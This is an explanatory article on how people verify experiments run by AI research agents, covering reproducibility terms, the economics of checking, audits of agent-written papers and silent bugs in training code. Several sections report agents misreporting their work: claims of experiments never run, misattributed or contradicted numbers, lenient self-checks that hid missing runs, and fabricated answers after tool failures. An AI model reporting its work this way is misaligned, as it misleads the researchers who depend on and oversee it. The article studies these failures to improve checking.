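# Verifying and judging AI-run experiments as a human research skill

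## What it means to verify an experiment, and why the skill may be rising

Verification means checking whether a reported result is correct and whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Scientists have always done this as referees, rivals and co-authors, mostly in the time left over from their own experiments. Research agents are changing how they divide their time between the two. These are AI systems that plan an experiment, write the code, run it and write up the outcome with little human help. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do.

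Someone has to decide which of those results to believe, and some economists and scientists expect this to become human researchers' main job. Knowing how these experiments are structured makes the work easier to understand.

### The parts of a machine-learning experiment

Research agents can act most freely in machine learning, because the whole experiment is a computer program. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. Training means giving the model examples and making small changes to those numbers until its answers improve.

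The researcher divides the available examples into training, validation and test data. The researcher uses the training data to adjust the model and the validation data to make choices along the way, such as which settings to keep or when to stop. Because the researcher keeps whatever scores best on the validation data, those scores tend to overstate the model's performance. The researcher therefore leaves the test data unused until the end, then publishes the model's score on them.

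A metric expresses performance as a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. An accuracy of 64% means little alone, so the researcher also scores a baseline, the existing method that the new one is compared with. Results also depend on chance, because the model's adjustable numbers usually start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Running the same code with the same seed should give nearly the same result, and changing the seed shows how much the result varies by chance.

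While the program runs, it writes dated logs of its settings, scores and error messages. The experiment's artifacts are its code, logs, data and output files. The report is written separately afterwards, and most readers never look at the artifacts.

Suppose a research agent reports that a new training method raises accuracy from 62.0% to 64.5% on 1,000 test questions. The baseline got 620 questions right and the new method got 645, so the claim rests on a difference of 25 questions. A careful reader would want to know much more before believing it.

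- Do the output files contain 645 correct answers, and did they come from the run that the report describes?
- Did the code do what the report says it did? Did the new method actually run, and did the scoring program mark answers correctly?
- Had the model met any of the 1,000 questions during training, or had the agent looked at test scores while choosing its settings?
- Did the baseline get the same data, the same computing time and as much tuning as the new method?
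- How much does either score move when only the seed changes, and how many other variants did the agent try and drop?
- Does the gain disappear when it ought to, for instance when a dummy replaces the new ingredient?
- Is the conclusion about this model and these questions, or about training in general?

A reader who has only the report must take the agent's word on every one of these points.

### Four acts of checking

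People use "checking" for at least four activities, and each can succeed where the others fail. The standard terms cover these activities unevenly. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen, 2026) cites a survey in which 45% of machine-learning papers used "reproducibility", "repeatability" and "replicability" interchangeably.

The easiest check is to rerun the code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves the word "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. If a colleague reruns the agent's program and gets 64.5% again, she knows that the program runs and that the agent did not make the number up, but little else. For example, if the scoring program marks some wrong answers as right, it will do so again on her machine.

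She could instead repeat the study independently, with her own code and a fresh set of questions. The National Academies call agreement between such studies "replicability" and treat it as a matter of degree. Repeating the study tests far more, because she is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the agent. It also takes far more work, and a failure to replicate is hard to interpret because the original may be wrong or the new questions may differ in some way that matters.

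Checking that the report matches the artifacts requires no new experiment. The colleague opens the output files and looks for the 645. She may find it, or she may find that 64.5% was the score on the validation data, or the best of five runs when the report mentions only one. The usual vocabularies have no settled name for this check, presumably because people assume that authors know which experiments they ran, an assumption that needs testing with research agents.

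The last step is to judge whether the conclusion follows from the results. Even if every number is real and every file is in place, the claim "the new method raises accuracy" may be unjustified, because the baseline had a quarter of the tuning or because a difference of 25 questions could be due to chance. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* comes close to this step with one of its three categories, "inferential reproducibility", which means reaching the same scientific conclusion by reanalysis or by an independent replication. Snelleman and colleagues define reproducibility as a whole by the conclusion. They call a study reproducible if independent investigators, working from the documentation, can draw the same conclusions, whether through the same outcome, the same analysis or the same interpretation. They consider rerunning code too narrow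 a test. But agreement doesn't guarantee that a conclusion is correct, since two people can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same flawed comparison.

AI experiments were already hard to reproduce before agents arrived. Snelleman and colleagues cite one attempt to reproduce the 30 most cited AI studies, with a success rate of 50.0%, and a separate estimate of 63.5% for machine-learning studies. A failed attempt does not prove that the original study was wrong, since missing code or settings can also cause a failure. The investigators in the first project allowed 40 working hours per study, and 14 of their 22 attempts used all of that time. Snelleman and colleagues then rated 918 recent papers on how demanding it would be for an outsider to reproduce them. About 70% came with public code, and nearly 7% of the links to code were dead or empty.

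Competence at checking is hard to specify, even for people who study it. In that project, second reviewers rescored a sample of the papers. They agreed almost perfectly with the original scores for how well a paper documented its code (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement). The correlation was only 0.54 for how much expertise a checker would need, and the team dropped that rating from its analysis.

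### The argument in five premises

The case that checking is becoming the central human skill runs roughly as follows.

1. Running experiments is becoming cheap.
2. The results that agents report are often wrong.
3. The errors do not show in the written report.
4. Trained people can find them.
5. Machines cannot soon find them reliably on their own.

So checking becomes the scarce human contribution.

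*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this reasoning, applied to the whole economy rather than to research alone. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the outcome falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. The widening gap between the two costs is work that agents can do but nobody can afford to check. The paper argues that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because a person can check each of them in seconds. An experiment that took an agent three days to run takes much longer to check.

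*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) contains a small formal model of the same shift. A worker can do a task herself at cost C_w or hand it to an AI at cost C_a. The AI gets it right with probability p_a. If she checks with effort s, she pays C_v(s) and catches an error, where there is one, with probability φ(s); she then redoes the task. The expected cost of delegating is

C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · C_w.

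The share of tasks in which an error slips through is (1 − p_a) · (1 − φ(s)). If an agent is right 70% of the time, 15 of every 100 results go out wrong when the checker catches half of its errors, and 3 when the checker catches 90%. In this model, only the worker's efficiency at the task matters before AI, while her reliability as a checker also matters afterwards. The model treats checking as unnecessary in the earlier period, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% reproduction rate among famous human-run studies. Still, it seems right that checking matters more once AI does the task.

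Premises 2 and 3 depend on how often agents' papers misstate the work behind them, and the rates are high enough to take seriously. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. After thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt reached 15% of the human method's gain.

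Premise 4 deserves more attention than it gets. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. They evidently choose what to question with some care, but the messages can't show whether they catch the errors.

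The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that someone will want the checking done. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect that firms will often find it profitable to use unchecked work. In that case, good checkers would be rare but not in demand.

### Is it experiments that have become cheap, or ideas?

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest evidence for premise 1. It combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers from the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI, but that average covers only those who saved time on balance, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity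 Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the researchers surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of the work over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The team recruited participants through online panels, which may have overrepresented keen AI users.

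The 41% mostly reflects a shortage of resources for running experiments, rather than of people to check them. A biologist with forty untested hypotheses lacks bench space, reagents and the weeks needed to grow cells, whereas a machine-learning group with forty finished reports from its agents lacks people who can read code and logs skeptically. More reviewers would help the machine-learning group immediately but would hardly help the biologist. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, made the same distinction after interviewing Codreanu: in mathematics and computing, verification means reviewing a proof or a program, whereas in the physical sciences, checking the model's output means doing the experiment. For much of science, then, the survey supports a weaker claim than premise 1, that ideas have become easier to generate but experiments have not become easier to run.

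The survey measured checking directly. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters, which is a meaningful but small part of a scientist's week. In the interview with Gamble, Codreanu calls this a "verification tax", and he does not expect better models to eliminate it in the short or medium term.

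Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a July essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the same imbalance from the toolmakers' side. Agents make hypotheses and candidate solutions abundant, while refuting them remains slow and expensive. In one case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. Finding out which worked required tests on live human liver cells, in which neither of Peltz's drugs helped and two of the agent's did. The essay's remedies follow from cases like this one and focus mainly on laboratories, with public money for experimental facilities and automated labs. On people, the essay warns that agents could "de-skill" young scientists before they develop judgement, and suggests that training include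 periods of work without agents.

The essay treats mathematics and computer science as the major exceptions because a computer can validate their results. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Machine learning experiments also run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. But no proof checker can certify that a gain of 2.5 points came from the new training method rather than from a mistake in the comparison. The five-premise argument is therefore most likely to hold in machine learning, where experiments are fast but their conclusions can't be checked mechanically.

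OpenAI reports that its own researchers are running more experiments than before. Agents can still be expensive to run, even there. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites later OpenAI figures showing that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and that agent bills run as high as $23,000 a day.

### Two rival views

Some people who accept that execution is getting easier think the scarce skill is choosing what to work on. In DeepMind's essay, Alex Davies, who helps lead the company's work on AI for mathematics, imagines machines making the discoveries while mathematicians understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) offers some support for this view. In that project, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists'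 own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect is absent) without prompting, and automated judges agreed only weakly with the experts. The gap may not last, since a fairly small model that the team trained on the human ratings came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests the last two with the problem fixed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the expert baseline's score with less than half the computing. Interpreting results is similar to judging whether a conclusion follows. If models are already strong at that and nobody has yet tested them on picking problems, then the people who bet on choosing questions as the human skill have the stronger case here.

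The other rival view is that AI will take over checking next. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright argues that AI makes scientific judgement more valuable, but the first remedy he lists is automated checks wherever possible. Thang Luong of DeepMind, who foresees "proof indigestion" as AI generates proofs faster than people can read them, also wants automated verification to become standard. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that the share of errors the best models detect in policy-evaluation papers rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. Catalini and colleagues distrust automated checking because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks and so produce false confidence, and Premise 5 depends on whether they are right.

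## How often agents' reports match the work behind them

The case for checking as a human skill depends on agents' results being wrong fairly often. This is hard to measure for open research questions because they have no answer key. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore asked scientists to write down what a good answer would have to contain, before they saw any agent's work.

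### Fifteen open problems, nine agents

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. They come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent can pursue all of them in code. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

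Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, plus a full statement of the scientist's requirements. It had internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems and produced 135 papers, with code and logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then acted as judge and worked through a checklist for each paper, covering three conditions:

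- **Integrity.** The paper contains no invented or untraceable claims. Every number in it must trace to a log, for instance.
- **Completeness.** The agent has supplied all the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's own bar for a successful follow-up.

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none met the scientist's standard, so no paper met all three criteria. The most common integrity problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), followed by numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had never done (68). Only two papers contained hard-coded results, meaning that the agent had typed a number into the program and presented it as computed.

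| Agent | Papers passing integrity, every item required (of 15) | Papers passing integrity, 90% of items required (of 15) | Share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
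| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54% |

The average over nine agents is a poor guide to any one of them, and it obscures a steep improvement between releases. Claude Opus 5 passed no papers and Opus 5.5 passed four, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed six and its GPT-6 Astra passed eleven. A case for human checkers that rests on the figure of 114 is therefore likely to go out of date quickly.

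### What strict grading does to the headline

A paper fails on integrity if it fails any item on its checklist, and the checklists average about 18 items. If an agent satisfies each item independently with probability p, its chance of a clean paper is p^18, which is about 70% when p is 0.98 and 15% when p is 0.90. Real failures tend to cluster in the same papers, so more papers pass than this formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, met 89% of the items, and 40% of its papers passed. Even so, modest differences in how often agents satisfy items lead to large differences in how many papers pass. The same set of judgments can be reported as 84% of papers failing or 20% of items failing.

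Lee and colleagues also report results under looser grading that requires only 90% of the items, which usually means allowing one miss. Failures then drop from 114 to 104. Claude Opus 5.5 goes from four passes to nine, so strictness matters a good deal for that agent, but it can't explain why six agents still pass nothing.

Zero tolerance is fairer for some items than for others. An agent that reports an experiment it never ran deserves to fail, no matter how good the rest of the paper is. Reporting ten seeds when nine ran is less serious, yet each counts as one failure.

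Human papers contain mistakes and inconsistencies too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 per paper. Between 24% and 36% of the papers, depending on where they appeared, had at least one mistake that might be substantive. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) compared methods sections with code in 44 bioinformatics projects and found an average inconsistency ratio of about 22%. These studies measure different things from the integrity checklist, and Lee and colleagues graded no human papers for comparison. Their result therefore shows that most of these agents report unreliably, but not how much worse they are than people.

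### Agents pass their own checks too easily

The agents had several chances to catch these problems. To find out why they didn't, Lee and colleagues examined the working records of 64 runs. Claude Opus 5 drafted the findings, and three of the researchers checked each one. In 58 runs they found lenient self-verification, meaning the agent treated a narrow check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

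In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical function at two settings of a simulation, but the script that launched the experiments included those families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, but took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Anyone who compared the output files with the original plan would have noticed the missing runs.

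The 64 records covered whole runs, some of them thousands of steps long, though EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* described them as self-assessments that reviewers found too forgiving. The count of 58 shows only how many runs contained the behavior at least once. The published list covers seven of the nine agents and includes no runs by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. All six runs without the behavior came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 12 of the 64, so 58 in 64 is probably too high a rate for the best agents.

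### Fabrication, misattribution and honest error

Only some mismatches between a report and the work behind it are fabrication, which means reporting a result that no experiment produced. Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of an experiment, metric or run that did not produce it. An honest error is any mistake by an author who was trying to report accurately, so a misattributed number may also be an honest error.

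The agent in the earlier example reported that a new training method reached 64.5% accuracy. If it wrote down a plausible score without testing the method, it fabricated the result, and no output file would contain the 645 correct answers.

In one case of misattribution from the same 135 papers, an agent working on a quantum-computing problem reported a fidelity (a measure of how closely a quantum state matches its target) of 0.9992 for its proposed method. The value was in the agent's files, but it came from the baseline run.

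Claude Opus 4.8 made what looks like an honest error. It used 27 features to describe each molecule, but the table in its paper listed only 17 because it had added ten partway through without updating the table. It declared the paper verified before it found and fixed the mismatch on a later reading. Human authors make similar mistakes. *SciCoQA* (2026), a study of mismatches between papers and code, lists some ordinary causes: different people write the text and the code, authors simplify a description to make it readable, or the code changes after they have written the text.

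*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measures which kind of failure is most common. It breaks the combined verdicts from the benchmark's 540 released judgments, four for each paper, into 2,376 integrity items. Items on whether the paper matches the code failed 52% of the time, those on whether numbers can be traced failed 38%, and those on hard-coded values failed 1%. In a typical failure, an agent reported 400 passes through the training data when its logs recorded 320.

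They then labelled 256 numbers by hand, from 18 papers. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction mistakes rather than results. Among the remaining 211:

- 158 were traceable to the right result;
- 47 appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong source;
- 6 were nowhere in the files.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values in the wrong place. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and correcting for that lowers the share to 81%. Agents may have computed the six missing numbers without saving them, or quoted them from earlier literature, so their absence doesn't prove fabrication. Two members of the research team labelled the numbers, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 that both labelled.

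"Mostly misattribution" is a fair summary of the unsupported numbers, but it understates the problems in the papers as a whole. The judge found false claims of completed work in half of the papers, and an agent that describes an experiment it never ran has invented something, even if every figure in the paper is real. A real number from the right experiment can also mislead, as when the agents in Owen and Bye's study submitted the best of many near-identical runs.

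The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Misattribution is largely a record-keeping problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert values into their papers directly from clearly labelled result files instead of retyping them.

### Why finding the number proves little

Searching an agent's files for a reported number catches crude fabrications but not misattributed numbers, which are in the files by definition. In the hand-labelled samples, a simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The files also hold so many numbers that coincidental matches are common. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported values slightly to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

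Their own checker tests whether the number belongs to the result the sentence describes. It uses no language model, only two checks that anyone can rerun.

The first compares contexts. The checker collects the set of words around the number in the paper, C, and the set of words that label each matching entry in the files, E, including the file's name. The score for an entry is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|),

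where the bars count words. If the sentence contributes nine words, the label has four and they share three, the two sets together contain ten words and the score is 3 / (√10 · √9), or about 0.32. The best-scoring entry must reach at least 0.12.

In the other test, the checker repeats the search with ten nearby values as decoys. For 0.8749, it also tries 0.8747, 0.8751 and so on. If any decoy scores as well as the real value, the match could be luck, so the checker withholds approval.

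In one paper, an agent reported an entropy (here a property of a simulated quantum system) of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a model that reads raw sensor data. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The checker did not certify the result, and the human labellers independently judged that it came from the wrong source.

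The labellers judged 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%) to be traceable. However, the checker certifies only about a quarter of the results in a paper, and the labellers also traced 80 of the 126 results it did not certify. It missed some of these because they sat in sentences crowded with other numbers, which dilutes the overlap in words. Others came from large grids of similar results, where a decoy fits as well as the true value. Reading "not verified" as "false" would therefore have caught 46 real problems but wrongly flagged 80 traceable results.

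That makes the checker useful for deciding where a person should look, since it can clear some numbers with little effort and leave the others for someone who can open the logs. Even a certified number may be wrong if the experiment behind it was flawed.

### A second judge passed twice as many papers

GPT-6 Astra judged the benchmark and also scored highest on it, which is a good reason to check its grades with another model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and checklists. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed twelve, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

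The two judges were much closer on individual items. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only about five percentage points fewer items per paper than the other judge. Their verdicts on whole papers differed more because, under strict grading, a different judgment on one item can reverse the verdict.

If the second judge changed verdicts at the same rate across all 135 papers, the share failing would drop from 84% to roughly 60%. This extrapolation is crude because the 30 papers were not a random sample and Claude Opus 5.5 graded most of them only once. Nobody has settled which judge was right where they disagreed. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to assess some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them, and the grading matched the scientists on all 41 points about whether a paper met its goal. But they didn't ask the scientists to trace numbers to logs, so this agreement does little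 to support the integrity verdicts.

The ranking of the agents is more certain than how often their reports match their work. Both judges found the fewest integrity problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, although each judge comes from the same company as some of the agents it graded. The word-matching checker, which doesn't have this potential bias, certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's in the papers it could process, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. It disagreed with the original judge about Claude Opus 5.5, certifying only 14% of its numbers. One possible reason is that the original judge had only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so it would have missed problems outside the main results.

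### Other audits, other rates

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure for a different set of agents in *Beyond the Text*. They started with 188 projects from AutoSOTA, an automated system that looks for improvements on the best published AI models. They set aside 92 as unverifiable, rather than inconsistent, because the report, code, data or trained model was missing. In 28 of the remaining 96 (29%), they found at least one conflict between the report and the code.

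However, they could reproduce the reported scores in only 33 of the 96 projects, and only 25 projects both had reproducible scores and matched their descriptions. Counting every project that did not pass both tests would raise the 29% figure to 74%. Much of that increase comes from missing or broken files. In one project, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page.

Rerunning the code would not have revealed the problem in eight projects either, because their scores were reproducible even though the reports misdescribed the work. In one of them, the agent credited an improvement to one technique while its code used another.

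Mismatch rates also vary with the agent's design. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), mismatches between paper and artifacts ranged from 5% for OpenAI's Codex to 77% for Kimi Code. In *ScientistOne* (2026), Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues audited 75 papers from five systems, including one they built at Google to keep track of its evidence. As it drafts a paper, their system tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in a log, and a program then checks that the source exists and that the main score is right. Its scores held up in all 12 of the papers they could test, and its description matched the code in 14 of 15. Among the other four systems, scores held up in as few as 42% of papers, and descriptions matched the code in 20% to 80%. Because the system's builders ran the audit, the comparison needs independent confirmation, but it fits the view that much misreporting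 comes from poor record-keeping. Some groups already track evidence on a large scale. In an experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents maintained a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

Agents can also lean towards modest claims. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which researchers read all the code the agents committed. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, and they supplied a single script to reproduce every result. Seven of 11 people surveyed had instead expected them to cherry-pick results or keep analysing until something looked significant. The scientists whose unpublished research questions the agents had worked on still rejected both of the agents' papers.

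## Silent bugs: code that runs and gives wrong results

A silent bug is a mistake in a program that finishes normally and shows no error message but gives a wrong result. The result can be wrong even when it comes from the right run and is correctly labelled in the logs. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam et al., 2021) describes a user who trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it to disk and immediately reloaded it. The reloaded model scored 50%, no better than guessing, and someone who had not tested it again would have gone on using it.

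A silent bug is more dangerous than a crash because a crash stops the program, so the researcher knows to look for a cause. Silent bugs also differ from design flaws, where the code does what its author intended but the experiment can't support the conclusion, perhaps because the baseline got a quarter as much tuning as the method it was compared with. A checker can often find a design flaw by thinking about the plan, but to find a silent bug she has to look at what the program actually did.

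### Why these bugs survive in machine learning

In most software, a bug eventually produces output that someone recognises as wrong, such as a payslip for the wrong amount. This is less likely in machine learning because training adjusts the model to reduce its errors even when the code has a bug. If a bug garbles one training example in twenty, the model still learns from the other nineteen and performs only slightly worse. One developer, discussing a wrongly set parameter, told Tambon and colleagues, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway", meaning if training still settles on an acceptable result.

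A researcher can seldom spot a silent bug from the score alone. If the correct accuracy is 61%, a reported 64.5% looks just as reasonable. Software testers use the word "oracle" for any means of deciding whether an output is right. A payroll program has one, since an accountant can work out a few payslips by hand. An experiment has no oracle for its main result (the test-oracle problem), because the researcher is running it to find out something nobody knows.

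*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts silent bugs in the shared code that most experiments rely on into nine types. Only one type, wrong gradients, has a general oracle, meaning a general way to check whether a result is correct. A gradient gives the direction in which the training program should adjust each of the model's numbers, and a tester can check it by changing the number slightly and measuring the effect. For three other types, testers can catch some bugs by running the same code in two ways and comparing the results. The remaining five types have no general oracle.

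A researcher who doesn't know the right answer may still know that two answers should agree. For example, saving a model shouldn't change its accuracy. Comparing such answers reveals several of the following bugs.

### Misaligned labels

Each training example pairs an input with a label, the correct answer. Programs often keep inputs and labels in separate lists and match them by position. If the code shuffles one list but not the other, nearly every input is paired with another example's label, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which is easy to notice.

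A partial misalignment is harder to spot. Suppose the examples come from twenty files, and in one of them a skipped blank line moves every label down a row. About 5% of the labels are now unreliable. The model learns from the rest, and its accuracy may drop by only a point or two. If the fault is in the test data instead, even a perfect model can't score much above 95%.

In language models, misaligned labels can also make results look too good. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so the label at each position is the token that follows. If the code doesn't shift the labels by one place, the model only has to repeat the token it has just read, and its training error drops almost to zero.

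The simplest way to find either fault is to print some random examples from every file beside their labels and read them.

### Loss averaged the wrong way

The loss measures the error that training reduces. For a language model, the program averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch of texts. It should leave out padding, the filler added to short texts to make them as long as the others.

When a batch is too large for a computer's memory, programs can use gradient accumulation, which means processing the batch in pieces and combining the results before adjusting the model. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a guide to the company's widely used training library, gives a case in which four pieces of eight examples each act as one batch of 32.

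Take two pieces with total losses L₁ and L₂ and token counts m₁ and m₂. The correct average is

(L₁ + L₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

The faulty code averages each piece separately and then averages the averages:

½ · (L₁/m₁ + L₂/m₂).

The results agree when the pieces have equal numbers of tokens. But suppose one piece has 90 tokens and a total loss of 90, while the other has 10 tokens and a total loss of 30. The correct average is 120/100, or 1.2, but the faulty code gives 2.0. The faulty code also gives each token in the short piece nine times as much influence on training as each token in the long one.

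*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, October 2024) reported that this fault affected training programs across the field. Daniel and Michael, who develop the Unsloth training library, kept the batch at 16 examples and changed only the number of pieces. The loss should have stayed the same, but it rose as the number of pieces grew. When they removed the division by token counts, the curves coincided, so the fault lay in the division and not in rounding errors, which had been a popular explanation. They then worked with Hugging Face on a correction. Another developer had noticed the discrepancy in 2021.

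The sign of this bug is a loss that changes with a setting that shouldn't affect it. The reported loss can be too high or too low. Daniel and Michael argue that the faulty average always comes out higher, but their algebra assumes the same total loss in each piece. A similar bug in the Keras study made the reported loss too low. A batch of two examples had an average loss of 10 and a final batch of one had a loss of 9, so the program reported 9.5 instead of 9.67.

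*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains how such a simple mistake lasted so long. The code came from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, where engineers pack texts into pieces with the same number of tokens. The shortcut was correct for those equal pieces but became wrong when people reused the code for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers of varying length.

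This averaging fault can distort published comparisons. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an open language model, reports that its models performed worse than models trained with other software, and traces the gap largely to this fault. *SFT-then-RL* describes the same fault in a standard training method that newer methods use as a baseline, along with a more damaging one in the component that adjusts the model. Correcting both faults measurably improved the standard method. A new method can therefore appear better because of a bug in the baseline, even if the new method's own code is correct.

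Averaging by text can also be a legitimate choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, points out that this method gives every answer equal weight regardless of length, and that changing this one line can make a model's answers gradually get shorter. The line is a silent bug if the researcher meant to weight every token equally instead, so a checker has to know what she intended before judging it.

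### The wrong prompt template

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the answer begins, and these markers differ between model families. If an evaluation script leaves them out or uses another family's, the model still answers every question, but its answers tend to be worse and may ramble so much that the scoring program can't find the chosen option. A model capable of 70% might then score 62%, which looks like a normal score for a slightly weaker model.

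A researcher can usually find the problem by reading the complete input for a single question, including the markers. A baseline that scores well below its published result is also a warning sign. The bug matters most when it affects only one side of a comparison, such as when an agent corrects the template for its new method but not for the baseline.

Meng and colleagues found a related fault when they audited agents' papers. One program tuned itself only if a certain setting was absent from the computer. The setting was absent while the agent developed the program, which scored 26.26. The setting was present when the auditors reran the program, so it skipped the tuning and scored 22.34. Both scores beat the human experts' 21.89, so neither would have looked suspicious.

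### Failed calls that count as wrong answers

Many experiments send questions to a model over the internet, and some of these calls fail because the server is busy or the user has exceeded a usage limit. If the experiment's code stores an empty answer instead of retrying the call, the scoring program marks that answer as wrong.

This can produce the whole gain from 62.0% to 64.5% in the earlier example. Suppose the new training method does nothing, and both models can answer 645 of the 1,000 questions. The agent happens to test the baseline at a busy hour, and 39 calls fail at random. The baseline would have answered about 64.5% of those questions, or 25, correctly. Its score falls from 645 to 620, and the agent reports an improvement of 2.5 percentage points.

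Every number in that report would match the logs, and rescoring the saved answers would give 620 again. To find the bug, a checker has to count the answers. The baseline's file contains only 961, and 620 out of 961 is 64.5%.

Agents handle obvious failures better than silent ones. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that were denied access usually admitted that they had failed. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, they repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested services that return an empty list when they don't recognise a search term. In the 94 runs that ended with an empty list, agents tried another term 11 times and never recovered the data. Most hedged their answers, but 28% stated outright that something didn't exist when it did. These agents were fetching data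 rather than scoring models, but agents running experiments have made similar mistakes, such as plotting rate-limit errors as a finding.

### A fallback that replaces the method

Programmers often write code that tries A and, if A fails, does B. This keeps a page working on a shopping website, but in an experiment A may be the new method and B an old one. If A fails on every input, the program runs B throughout and the agent reports B's score under A's name. The new method then appears to make no difference if B is the baseline, or appears to work if B is a standard method stronger than the baseline.

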